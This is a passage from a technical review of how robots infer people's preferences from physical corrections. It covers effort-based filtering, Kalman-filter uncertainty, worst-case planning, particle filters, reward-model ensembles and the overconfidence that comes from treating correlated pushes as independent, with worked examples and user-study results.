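| Probability that the push is explained (p) | Share of the full update (w) | New weight on height |
|---|---|---|
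| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | −0.106 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.016 |

The old rule would have given −0.2 every time. The scaled rule matches it when the push looks efficient and produces almost no update when p is 0.01. But in the middle row, a push that is 90 per cent likely to be unexplained still gets half the full update, because eᵃ is slightly above 1, while g can't exceed 0.121 for a change of two units, whatever ν is. If the designers measured height in units ten times as large, that ceiling would be ten times as high and the robot would discount the push much more.

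The strength of the filter depends on choices that have nothing to do with the person. Bobu and colleagues note that the filter vanishes if ν is very small or very large. They advise tuning ν on the calibration pushes until the unexplained ones barely change the weights, and say they can't yet do this automatically.

### Tests with people

To get calibration data, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The researchers told each person to change one thing: the cup's height above the table, its distance from them, or its angle. Participants intervened once per run, and the robot recorded the push without learning from it. Afterwards the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included some of these features and not others, so they could use the same push as both an explained and an unexplained case.

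Explained pushes had significantly higher values of β̂ than unexplained ones (p = 0.0017). Values for unexplained pushes were close to zero, while those for explained pushes varied widely because some people steered the arm more efficiently than others. The unexplained pushes also changed the known features substantially, so a robot using the old rule would have learned something false from them.

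A second study, also with 12 participants, tested the method while the robot was learning. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants saw the faulty motion and the target motion, practised once, and then did two recorded rounds with each learning rule, without knowing how either worked.

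When the robot lacked the feature, the new rule brought the feature counts of the robot's motion closer to the target's (p = 0.001), and the weights wandered less (p = 0.0025). Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). When the robot had the feature, neither closeness to the target (p = 0.9991) nor the path of the weights (p = 0.16) differed significantly between the rules. The rules were practically indistinguishable in closeness to the target, but a study with 12 people could easily miss a modest difference in the path of the weights.

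The benefit is limited. A robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle, but it avoids making the height wrong too. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when no weights explain a push, a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what the person meant. A robot only assisting nearby could dismiss the push and carry on.

Everyone in these studies pushed on purpose. The effort test might also catch some accidental pushes, since a knock in a random direction usually wastes effort. But if a sleeve drags the arm straight down, the push appears to waste no effort, and only a classifier that uses the force signal could catch it.

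### When a known feature explains the wrong thing

The effort test relies on the missing feature and the known ones leading to different motions. Bobu and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole motion. Demonstrations leave time for the full calculation, so the robot kept a probability for each combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Its features were the efficiency of the path, the height of the cup and the distance from a laptop.

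Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to the table while keeping it away from their body. The robot's features did not include the cup's distance from the body. At first the method worked. The robot spread its probability across all the weights and favoured the lowest values of β, as it should when its features can't explain the movements it observes.

The researchers then changed the person's starting position. Some participants now chose routes that also kept the cup away from the laptop. The robot concluded from one of these routes, with high confidence, that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body. After one of those demonstrations, the robot's confidence was low again.

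The same thing should happen with pushes, although Bobu and colleagues didn't test it. If the laptop and the person are on the same side of the arm, a push away from the person is also directly away from the laptop. The smallest push with the same effect on the laptop feature is then almost identical to the person's push. The effort gap is close to zero, β̂ is very high, and the robot applies nearly the full update to the wrong weight. People may not notice the mistake while the laptop and the person stay in place, because avoiding the laptop also keeps the cup away from the person. If someone moves the laptop, the robot will avoid its new position and may pass close to the person.

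A longer list of features makes the right explanation more likely to be available, but it also adds wrong ones that happen to fit. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem that only more varied input can solve, because then no single wrong explanation fits all of it. Pooling the 12 demonstrations had some of this effect. The laptop explanation stayed slightly ahead of the others, but the robot's confidence in it was low.

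The method also makes the opposite mistake. When people demonstrated how to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the height at every point of the path, so the best motion was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. Sensible demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave. Pooling helped here too, and the robot inferred the correct weights from all 12 demonstrations together.

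The online method for pushes does not pool evidence across pushes. The robot computes β̂ afresh from each push, decides how much to learn, and carries forward only its new estimate of the weights. Five inefficient pushes in a row would be good evidence that a feature is missing from the list, but the robot treats the fifth the same way as the first. It also stops registering new forces while it replans. If a person's first push makes sense only in combination with their second, the robot has already decided how much to learn from the first by the time the second arrives.

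## How does a robot keep track of how unsure it is?

The one-line rule and its variants store one number per feature, the robot's best estimate of the weight the person gives that feature. They don't record how much evidence supports the estimate. Losey and O'Malley give the example of a robot carrying coffee near a laptop and a table. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves the cup away from the table. The robot therefore lowers its weights on both, although the person may not mind the cup crossing the table. Losey and O'Malley argue that the robot should be confident about avoiding the laptop and unsure about the table. A single estimate can't express this difference, because a weight of −0.8 could come from one ambiguous push or from twenty clear ones.

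The difference affects what the robot does next. While someone is there to correct it, the robot can look for a situation that would resolve its uncertainty about the table. After that person leaves, it can stay away from the table to be safe.

### A Kalman filter for pushes

The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley built records the robot's uncertainty about each weight as a variance. It combines the Gaussian model of imprecise pushes, in which people aim for their best path and miss, with an assumption about how preferences change:

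θ now = θ before + m, with m ~ N(0, M)

The drift m is a small random change between one push and the next. It allows for people who don't know exactly what they want.

Take a single weight with variance P, and leave out the drift for now. The robot first works out how sensitive its best path is to the weight. This sensitivity, H, is the change in the best path's feature count when the weight rises by one. If the true weight differs from the estimate, the push should change the feature count by about H times the difference, plus the person's error n:

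Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ) ≈ H(θ − old θ) + n

Before the push arrives, the robot can already say how much this change is likely to vary. Its uncertainty about the weight contributes a variance of H²P, and the person's imprecision contributes N. The filter uses these quantities to set the gain K, which converts a change in the feature count into a change in the weight:

K = PH / (H²P + N)

new θ = old θ + K(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ))

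new P = (1 − KH)P

The product KH is the share of the expected variation that comes from the unknown weight, and each push reduces the variance by that share. Suppose the variance P starts at 1, H is 0.5 and N is 0.25. H²P and N are then both 0.25, so the share is one half and the first push reduces the variance from 1 to 1/2. For the second push, H²P is 0.125, so the share is one third and the variance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With a clumsier person, for whom N is 1, the first push reduces the variance by a fifth, to 0.8.

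| Pushes so far | Variance if N = 0.25 | Variance if N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Someone with four times the error variance has to push four times as many times to make the robot equally sure. The gain also shrinks as evidence accumulates, whereas the one-line rule uses a fixed step size. For the steadier person, the gain falls from 1 at the first push to 0.18 at the tenth.

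The formula for the variance does not include the size or direction of the push. Suppose the steadier person's first push lowers the feature count by one, which moves the weight from 0 to −1. A second push that lowers the count by one again moves the weight to −1.67, while one that raises it by one moves the weight back to −0.33. The variance is 1/3 in both cases, so two pushes that contradict each other make the robot exactly as confident as two that agree. An earlier push can still indirectly change how much a later one reduces the variance, because H depends on the current estimate. The filter also takes N as given and assumes that errors in different pushes are unrelated, so someone who repeats the same mistake makes the robot more confident in it each time.

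Drift sets a lower limit on the variance, because the filter adds M to P before each push. In the example with N = 0.25, a drift variance of 0.1 keeps P above about 0.27, however many pushes the person makes. Without drift, P falls below that level at the third push.

*BEE* (2026), a method for robots that learn from people taking over control, fits a Gaussian distribution to people's corrections of a proposed action. Where the corrections are consistent, the distribution is narrow and the robot has to stay close to them. Where they vary, the robot has more freedom to improve on its own. But the width of the distribution only measures how much the corrections differ from one another, and people can consistently make corrections that don't match what they want.

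### One push, two explanations

With several weights, P becomes a covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries record how the errors in different weights go together. H, N and M become matrices too:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

new P = (I − KH)(P + M)

The off-diagonal entries matter in the coffee example. One feature measures how much the cup's path passes over the laptop, and the other measures how much it crosses the table. Both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1 and no covariance. The two objects are so close that any path avoiding one avoids the other, so raising either weight by one would raise both feature counts by 0.5. The error variance is 0.25 for each feature, and there is no drift.

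A push now lowers both counts by one. The filter moves both weights to −0.8, reduces both variances to 0.6 and sets the covariance to −0.4. The variance of the sum of the weights has therefore dropped from 2 to 0.4, while the variance of their difference is still 2. The robot has learned that the person objects to something about the laptop and the table together, but nothing about which of the two they object to.

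Later the robot passes the laptop with the table well out of the way, and the person pushes again, lowering the laptop count by one. The laptop weight falls to −1.55. The table weight rises from −0.8 to −0.3, although this push had nothing to do with the table. The negative covariance corrects the table weight because, if the laptop explains more of the first push, the table explains less of it. Under the one-line rule, the table weight would have stayed at −0.8.

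The variances are now 0.375 for the laptop and 0.5 for the table, so the robot is more confident about the laptop, as Losey and O'Malley want. It took two pushes in different situations to produce this difference. After the first push, the two variances were equal.

Ngui and colleagues let the person create the second situation. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects around until the motion becomes acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the change. In one test, a laptop stood beside a cup that the robot had no reason to avoid. None of the four models they trained on corrections to the robot's motion learned that the laptop was the problem. When the training examples instead showed the laptop being moved, one of the models learned approximately the right preference. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so it's unclear how readily other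 people would teach a robot this way.

Abi Nader and colleagues' 2025 method for combining pushes with speech keeps part of the Kalman filter. It uses a gain of the same form to set how much the robot relies on the push and how much on the change suggested by the language model. However, the method sets the prior variance again at every intervention and carries over only the new weights. If the person mentions the same features, the tenth intervention starts from the same variance as the first, so the robot keeps no record of which preferences it has already learned well.

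### Choosing situations that teach the most

Because the new variance does not depend on what the person does, a robot can calculate it before the push. Losey and O'Malley use this to choose where learning takes place. From the available situations E, which might differ in the arm's starting position or in the layout of a virtual room, the robot picks

E = arg min ‖new P‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. The method is greedy, since it looks only one correction ahead.

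The robot looks for situations where a small change in its weights would produce a large change in its path. If the laptop is far from the planned path, H and the gain are zero for that feature, so a correction there cannot change the laptop weight. When Losey and O'Malley gave the robot equal uncertainty about the laptop and the table, it chose a start between them. When they made it less sure about the table, it started closer to the table, because a correction there would reduce its uncertainty more. For a single weight, with H and N as in the first example, a push near the table would reduce a variance of 1 to 0.5, while a push near the laptop would reduce a variance of 0.01 to 0.0099.

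They then simulated the learning process in 48 situations, varying the starting position and the places of the laptop and the table. The simulated person had true weights of +1 and −1, and the robot started with both estimates at 0. After each motion, the person found the point on the path furthest from where they wanted it and moved only that point towards its proper place. Such corrections are biased, so they break the filter's assumption that errors average out to zero.

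Three robots learned from this person, one using the Preference Perceptron, one using the Kalman filter, and one using the filter and also choosing its own situations. Losey and O'Malley gave the perceptron a step size equal to the filter's average gain at each stage, so bigger steps couldn't explain any advantage the filter had. Over 100 runs with randomly chosen situations, the filter's estimates approached the true weights faster, and its paths lost less reward. Choosing situations helped most when the robot began with an accurate estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

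This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The study had no human participants, and the robot that chose its own situations ran only once because its choices involved no randomness. The study measured the error in the weights and the lost reward, but not whether the covariance was accurate, meaning whether the true weights fell within the range the robot considered likely. A filter could score well on both measures and still be badly overconfident.

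The evidence from people is better for a related method that uses questions instead of pushes. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that shows someone two paths and asks which they prefer. The robot designs the surroundings of the paths, by moving objects on a table or changing road surfaces, to make the answer as informative as possible. Twenty-five participants answered six questions for each task. In a navigation task, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true one, compared with 0.57 for a robot that drew its paths from random surroundings and 0.38 for one that kept the surroundings fixed and planned from its average estimate. In a tabletop task the figures were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, but the difference between the first two was not significant.

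Situations that are informative for the robot can be unpleasant for the person. To find out whether someone minds coffee passing over their laptop, the robot has to plan a path close to the laptop. A virtual scene avoids the risk, but people can't push a simulated arm by hand in the ordinary way. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose the format of the feedback as well as the situation. It might request a correction in one place and simple approval in another, depending on the expected information and the effort for the person. They tested this only in simulation and assumed that the feedback is always accurate.

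### Planning for the worst plausible weights

When nobody is available to correct the robot, it can allow for its uncertainty in its plans. Losey and O'Malley construct a set Γ of plausible weights. It contains the current estimate and, for each of the k features, two more points one standard deviation away in opposite directions. (The directions come from the matrix square root of P.) The cautious robot then chooses the path whose worst score over this set is highest:

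ξ = arg max over ξ of [ min over γ in Γ of γ · Φ(ξ) ]

This worst case is fairly mild, because a weight with a Gaussian error lies more than one standard deviation below its estimate about 16 per cent of the time.

The formula is hard to solve for a real arm, because the planner would have to find the worst weights anew for every path it considers. Losey and O'Malley therefore swap the minimum and the maximum:

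γ = arg min over γ in Γ of [ max over ξ of γ · Φ(ξ) ]

The robot plans an ordinary best path for each of the 2k + 1 sets of weights, then follows the path that scores lowest under its own set. With two features, this takes five planning runs.

The swap can change the answer. Suppose the robot can carry the coffee over the laptop, over the table or around both, and the lengths of these routes cost 4, 4.5 and 5 points. It estimates that the person doesn't mind either crossing, but each weight has a standard deviation of 2. (The two cases where the person likes one of the crossings don't affect the result, so the table leaves them out.)

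| Route | Score as estimated | If the person minds the laptop | If the person minds the table | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | −4 | −6 | −4 | −6 |
| Over the table | −4.5 | −4.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Around both | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With the original formula, the robot carries the coffee around both objects, because that route's worst score, −5, is the highest of the three. With the swap, the robot compares the best score in each column: −4, −4.5 and −4. The lowest, −4.5, is for the case where the person minds the laptop. The robot plans as if that case were certain and takes the coffee over the table, the route with the worst possible outcome of the three.

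With the original formula, the robot looks for one path that is tolerable under every plausible preference. With the swapped one, it picks a single pessimistic preference and finds the ideal path for it. If the table were the only uncertain object in this example, the robot would avoid it under either version. The swapped planner does the same in Losey and O'Malley's illustrations, but they don't discuss the swap's drawbacks or score the cautious paths.

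Both versions also depend on how designers define the features. If a feature measures closeness to the person, its weight is negative, and a pessimistic robot makes the weight more negative and stays further away. If the feature measures distance from the person instead, its weight is positive, and a pessimistic robot lowers the weight and may pass closer than a robot that ignores uncertainty.

A simpler option is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the value of each action. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in a small grid world with one tile of unknown reward. The average estimated value is 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going around it, so the agent crosses. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent goes around. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pessimism to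 robots that learn from human takeovers. Its networks estimate a range of possible returns for each action, because people intervene late and inconsistently.

A robot needs some caution even when its average estimate is quite good, because a planner that searches for the highest score tends to find paths whose scores are too high by mistake. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect for rewards learned from people's comparisons. Searching harder reduced the true return by up to 76 per cent, although the learned rewards agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the comparisons held back for testing. In one task with human labels, the planner failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, even though it started from a policy trained by imitation that had opened the drawer in all 10 of its own runs. The safest remedy tested limits how far the planner can depart from its starting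 policy, according to how much the errors in the learned reward vary. It kept 86 to 94 per cent of that policy's return in two tasks.

### Lists of candidate weights

A Gaussian has only one peak, so it represents some kinds of uncertainty poorly. After the ambiguous push in the coffee example, the filter's best estimate was that the person cares about the laptop and the table equally, but people may be much more likely to care about just one of them. A robot that stores a list of candidates can give "only the laptop" and "only the table" a probability of about one half each, and give almost nothing to the compromise. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each push.

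The list can get too long. For six features, a covariance matrix has 21 distinct entries, whereas a list that allows ten values for each weight has a million candidates, and the robot has to update all of them while someone is holding its arm. A short list is enough when the unknown quantity is simple. Wang and Fitzgerald, for instance, score candidate positions for a robot's goal on a flat grid with one-centimetre spacing, which comes to 2,501 positions.

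Particle filters make lists practical for larger problems by concentrating the candidates, called particles, where the probability is high. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the filter draws a new set of particles from the old one after each observation. It draws them with probabilities given by their weights, so good candidates appear several times and poor ones may disappear. If someone's first few pushes are misleading, the filter may drop the correct candidate, which a full list would keep. Later pushes cannot restore it unless the filter also adds new candidates.

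*Don't Yell at Your Robot* (2024) uses particles to represent the motions that the person might be steering the arm towards. The robot weights each particle by how closely it matches the arm's velocity during the correction. As a safeguard, it then replaces some of the particles with new ones spread evenly over the possible actions on nearby objects. The proportion it replaces is one minus its confidence, so a robot with a confidence of 0.3 replaces 70 per cent of them. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter for a robot that helps a person operate it. Each particle is a possible goal, and the robot takes the one with the highest weight as its current estimate. A model of how goals change over time serves the same purpose as the drift in the Kalman filter.

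Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared representing a robot's beliefs as samples of weights with representing them as a Gaussian fitted to those samples. A simulated person gave the robot ten demonstrations of how to carry an object past obstacles. The robot then asked questions to improve its estimate, and it did worse when it used the Gaussian.

They also found a way of using the Gaussian that did better than the samples. People who are teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations may be careful about the laptop and careless about the distance to a bystander. The robot then becomes confident about the bystander without good evidence. The method identifies the features that the person seems to have neglected, discards the robot's beliefs about them, and asks about them. After five questions, this improved the reward by an average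 of 13 per cent over the standard method, which keeps the original beliefs. It also helped in a study with 12 participants, although there the researchers told the robot which feature lacked good evidence. Both tests began with demonstrations, but pushes could also make the robot overconfident if the person attends to only one feature at a time.

### Ensembles of reward models

Gaussians and lists over reward weights both need a set of features. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, avoid this by using neural networks that assign a reward directly to each state of the robot and its surroundings. Such a network has far too many parameters for a covariance matrix to be practical. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same feedback, starting each from different random values. When comparing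 two paths, the robot treats its estimate as certain if all three networks give the same path a higher reward, and as uncertain if they disagree.

The robot can show the person two paths and ask which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should best distinguish between the networks. Suppose two networks give the first path a 95 per cent chance of being preferred and the third gives it 5 per cent. The expected information from the answer is then about 0.65 bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If all three networks give the path a 50 per cent chance, the expected information is zero, because neither answer would favour one network over another.

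This robot does not become more cautious when its networks disagree, though. It plans by adding up their three scores, so it can choose a path that one network rates very highly even if another rates it poorly. Using the lowest score instead would give something like the worst-case planning above.

The deeper weakness is that disagreement between networks is an indirect measure of what the robot doesn't know. Three networks trained on the same misleading pushes may all learn the same wrong preference, and so few networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Networks can also disagree about details that don't matter. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares several robots that learn from people who take over the controls. On a task of picking up and placing a cup, a robot that requested help whenever its ensemble disagreed had an intervention rate of 0.16, compared with 0.10 when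 the person decided when to step in. The rate was 0.06 for a robot that could first ask a clarifying question and requested a takeover only if none of its possible actions would achieve the task.

Some recent systems use an ensemble to predict outcomes rather than preferences. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses one to predict what will happen after each of the robot's actions. When the predictions differ widely, the robot gives them less influence on its learning and avoids the action. Such a robot could be certain where the cup will go and still have no measure of how sure it is that the person wants it there.

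## Why does treating each push as independent evidence mislead the robot?

Most of the methods described so far combine pushes by multiplying their probabilities, as though each push were independent evidence. If the pushes share an error, the robot becomes too sure of its estimate. If they make sense only together, the robot can become sure of a preference the person doesn't have.

### From the chain rule to the product

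The exact way to split up the probability of a sequence is called the chain rule. For three pushes it gives

P(ξ′₁, ξ′₂, ξ′₃ | ξ₀, θ) = P(ξ′₁ | ξ₀, θ) × P(ξ′₂ | ξ′₁, ξ₀, θ) × P(ξ′₃ | ξ′₁, ξ′₂, ξ₀, θ)

As before, ξ₀ is the robot's initial plan, and ξ′₁, ξ′₂ and ξ′₃ are the intended trajectories. The chain rule holds for any sequence of events and assumes nothing about people. Most robots replace it with

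P(ξ′₁ | ξ₁, θ) × P(ξ′₂ | ξ₂, θ) × P(ξ′₃ | ξ₃, θ)

where ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ are the robot's plans at the time of each push. In the last two factors, the current plan has taken the place of the earlier pushes.

Treating the pushes as independent loses less information than it might seem to, because the current plan partly results from earlier pushes. Suppose someone pushes a mug down and the robot replans at a lower height. The observation model then gives another downward push a low probability if the mug is where the person wants it, but makes one likely if the mug is still too high. Multiplying the probabilities of the pushes handles both cases correctly because the new plan reflects everything relevant about the first push.

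But earlier pushes can affect the next one in ways that aren't visible in the plan. One person may have reached the current plan with a single push, while another needed five and now has a tired arm and little patience. The product gives their next pushes the same probability. It also leaves out habits. Someone who has pulled the mug towards their body with each of their last four pushes will probably do it again with the next, whatever they want.

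The product also mishandles later pushes. This error is harder to spot because later pushes don't appear as conditions in the chain rule either. They affect its first factor, P(ξ′₁ | ξ₀, θ), which is the probability that a person with weights θ makes this push for any reason, including as the first half of a two-part manoeuvre. The intended-trajectory model calculates that probability as if the person judged the push only by the path it immediately produces. In the long-run value model, the person does look ahead, but expects the robot to need no further pushes. Li and colleagues object that the earlier methods treat people as choosing each correction without regard to the ones they have made or are about to make.

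### Ten pushes that are worth two

Suppose each push gives the robot a direct but imprecise measurement of one reward weight, with an error variance of s². If the errors are unrelated, the average of n pushes has a variance of s²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors in n pushes each have variance s², and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The formula gives s²/n when r is 0, but s² for any number of pushes when r is 1, because each push repeats the same error.

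With ten pushes and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55s². Independent pushes would get there after 1.8, so the ten pushes are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Other cases work out as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 2 pushes | Worth of 10 pushes | Worth of 100 pushes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
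| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If a person's pushes have correlation r, they are worth at most 1/r independent pushes, so a correlation of 0.1 limits their value to that of ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly.

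Pushes by the same person can easily share an error. For example, the simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their body added that pull to every correction. Suppose the strength of the pull varies between people with a variance of 1, and each push also has an unrelated wobble with a variance of 1. The total error variance is then 2, and half of it is shared, so r is 0.5.

A single long push is a more extreme case. In the algorithm of Losey and colleagues, the product has one factor per timestep, so a push that lasts five timesteps contributes five factors. The person's grip and aim hardly change in that time, so the five factors together may provide barely more evidence than one. Designers can compensate with a smaller step size, but the right size depends on how long people push.

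Suppose a robot starts with a variance of 1 for some weight, then receives pushes with an error variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, which it combines as if they were independent. The table compares the variance the robot calculates with its actual expected squared error, and with the error of a robot that allows for the correlation.

| Pushes | Variance the robot calculates | Real squared error | Squared error if the robot allows for the correlation |
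|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The second push improves the estimate a little. By the fourth, the estimate is no better than it was after the first, and further pushes make it worse. After a hundred pushes, the estimate is almost as far from the truth as it was before the first push, but the robot calculates a variance of 0.02. By then the wobble has averaged out and the prior has almost no influence, so the remaining error comes from the person's pull, which the robot has learned as a preference.

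The Kalman filter of Losey and O'Malley becomes overconfident in the same way, because it too treats the errors in different pushes as unrelated.

### Correlation neglect

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from one another, describes it as a type of double-counting in which people treat what they hear from several others as independent when those others drew on a common source. In some of the models it covers, people who do this grow more and more confident in whatever the crowd currently believes. In a robot, the mistake comes from the designers, who build it into the observation model.

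Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what correlation neglect costs someone who combines their own information with a recommendation from an AI system. Their example is a doctor who doesn't realise that the recommendation already takes account of key test results. Let λ be the share of the system's evidence that the doctor already has, and let τ be the precision of the recommendation, meaning one divided by its error variance. If the doctor treats the two sources as independent, the expected squared error is

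1/T + 2λτ/T²

where T is the total precision that the doctor thinks they have. The first term is the error the doctor expects, and the second is the extra error due to the overlap. At zero overlap the second term vanishes. The formula also covers two equally imprecise pushes, with λ equal to the correlation. For the two pushes in the table above, T is 2 and τ is 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.125, or about 0.63.

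Amin and colleagues prove that more information can hurt someone who ignores the overlap, though it never hurts someone who allows for it. The recommendation makes the decision worse if more than half of its evidence is already known and it is weak enough. In longer sequences, the harm can start at lower correlations. In the table, the later pushes did harm at a correlation of exactly one half.

If the correlation is known, the fix is simple: give each source less weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives the correct weight for each of two equally precise sources as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is their overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, each source should get a weight of two thirds, so the pair counts as about 1.3 independent sources, as in the first table.

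A robot usually doesn't know how a person's errors are correlated. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) look for the strategy with the highest payoff under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states and two actions, that strategy uses one source of information and ignores the rest. A robot choosing between a high path and a low one, for a person who either wants the mug low or doesn't, would learn from one push and ignore the others. That seems too cautious for most corrections, because the worst possible correlation is unlikely and a second push usually adds information.

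A milder precaution is to average the evidence from related observations. In one version of their method, Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into 30 comparisons between matching points on the corrected and planned paths. Their formula multiplies the probabilities as if the comparisons were independent. But when they score a possible goal for the robot, they divide the logarithm of the product by the number of comparisons. Suppose each comparison is 1.2 times as probable under one goal as under another. Multiplying the 30 ratios makes the first goal 237 times as well supported, while averaging gives a ratio of 1.2. Averaging can reduce false confidence, but it can't correct a wrong conclusion because it doesn't change which goal scores higher.

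### How a squeezed bag becomes a preference

A robot can reach a wrong conclusion even if the person's hand never slips. In the grocery-bag example from Li and colleagues, the person can push only one of the two arms at a time, so moving the bag sideways takes one push that squeezes it and another that restores its shape.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, progress measures how far the bag has moved towards the right place, and distortion measures how misshapen it is. Person A wants progress but dislikes distortion, so A's reward is 4 × progress − 3 × distortion. Person B cares only about progress, so B's reward is 4 × progress.

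| | Progress | Distortion | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the squeezing push | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| After the restoring push | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The robot assumes that at each stage the person chooses between pushing and doing nothing according to the Boltzmann formula (often called a softmax choice) with β = 1. For simplicity, we ignore effort and suppose that the robot just bends its plan after each push.

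The squeezing push takes A's reward from 0 to −1, so its probability for A is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.269. It takes B's reward from 0 to 2, so its probability for B is 0.881. The restoring push gains A five points and B two, so its probability is 0.993 for A and 0.881 for B. The robot multiplies the two probabilities for each person and calculates that A would make both pushes with probability 0.267 and B with probability 0.776.

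If the robot started with equal probabilities, it now assigns B a probability of 74 per cent. This rises to 96 per cent after three such episodes and 99.5 per cent after five. Yet A would act the same way, because the two pushes together take either person from 0 to 4.

The restoring push does little to correct this, even though it is worth much more to A than to B. B was already very likely to make that push, and a probability can't exceed one, so the push is only 1.13 times as probable for A as for B. The robot therefore treats it as almost no evidence for A, while it treats the squeezing push, which was 3.3 times as probable for B as for A, as strong evidence for B.

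A lower β weakens every inference, including the mistaken one. After one episode, the robot gives B a probability of 51 per cent with β at 0.1 and 95 per cent with β at 3. At 0.1, however, it would also learn very little from ordinary pushes.

Li and colleagues attribute the misreading to the assumption of conditional independence. In this small example, the more specific error is that the robot calculates the probability of the squeezing push as though no other push would follow. A's next move does fit the assumption, because once the bag is out of shape, that move depends only on the bag's current state.

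The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the robot would also give B 74 per cent if the two pushes came from different tasks a week apart, provided that each met the same plan. The calculation ignores whether one push repaired damage done by the other. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) makes the same point about correlation neglect in general, that the order in which signals arrive is irrelevant. It also cites a 2022 result by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that someone can lead a person with this bias to almost any belief by sending many suitably correlated signals. A task that forces everyone to squeeze the bag before moving it produces correlated signals even though nobody is trying to deceive the robot.

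The one-line update rule happens to avoid the mistake. The squeezing push raises the distortion count by one and the restoring push lowers it by one, so the two changes to the weight on distortion cancel. They cancel only because the robot in this example doesn't replan between the pushes. If it did, it would plan the next stretch with a weight that favours squeezing the bag, and the person might have more to repair. Even when the changes cancel, the robot hasn't learned that A minds distortion.

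### Do people's corrections depend on what came before?

The example assumes that people make some pushes to prepare for or repair others. Some evidence for this comes from the 12-person study in which Losey and colleagues compared updating all the weights with updating one at a time, on an arm carrying a cup. Afterwards, participants rated several statements on a seven-point scale, including that some of their corrections were only meant to fix the effects of earlier ones, that they had tried to undo corrections because the robot had learned the wrong thing, and that they had to re-teach it something it knew at the start.

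Participants agreed less with this group of statements when the robot updated one weight at a time (p < 0.01). Consistent with this, that robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction for the cup's height and angle (p < 0.0001 for each). Losey and colleagues report only the difference between the two robots, so we don't know how often people made repair pushes.

A model that treats pushes as independent can also handle some of these repairs. If a clumsy push teaches the robot to tilt the cup, its new plan includes the tilt, and the observation model correctly predicts that the person will straighten the cup. But the robot doesn't reinterpret the earlier push as partly a mistake. It treats the tilt and its correction as separate evidence about what the person wants.

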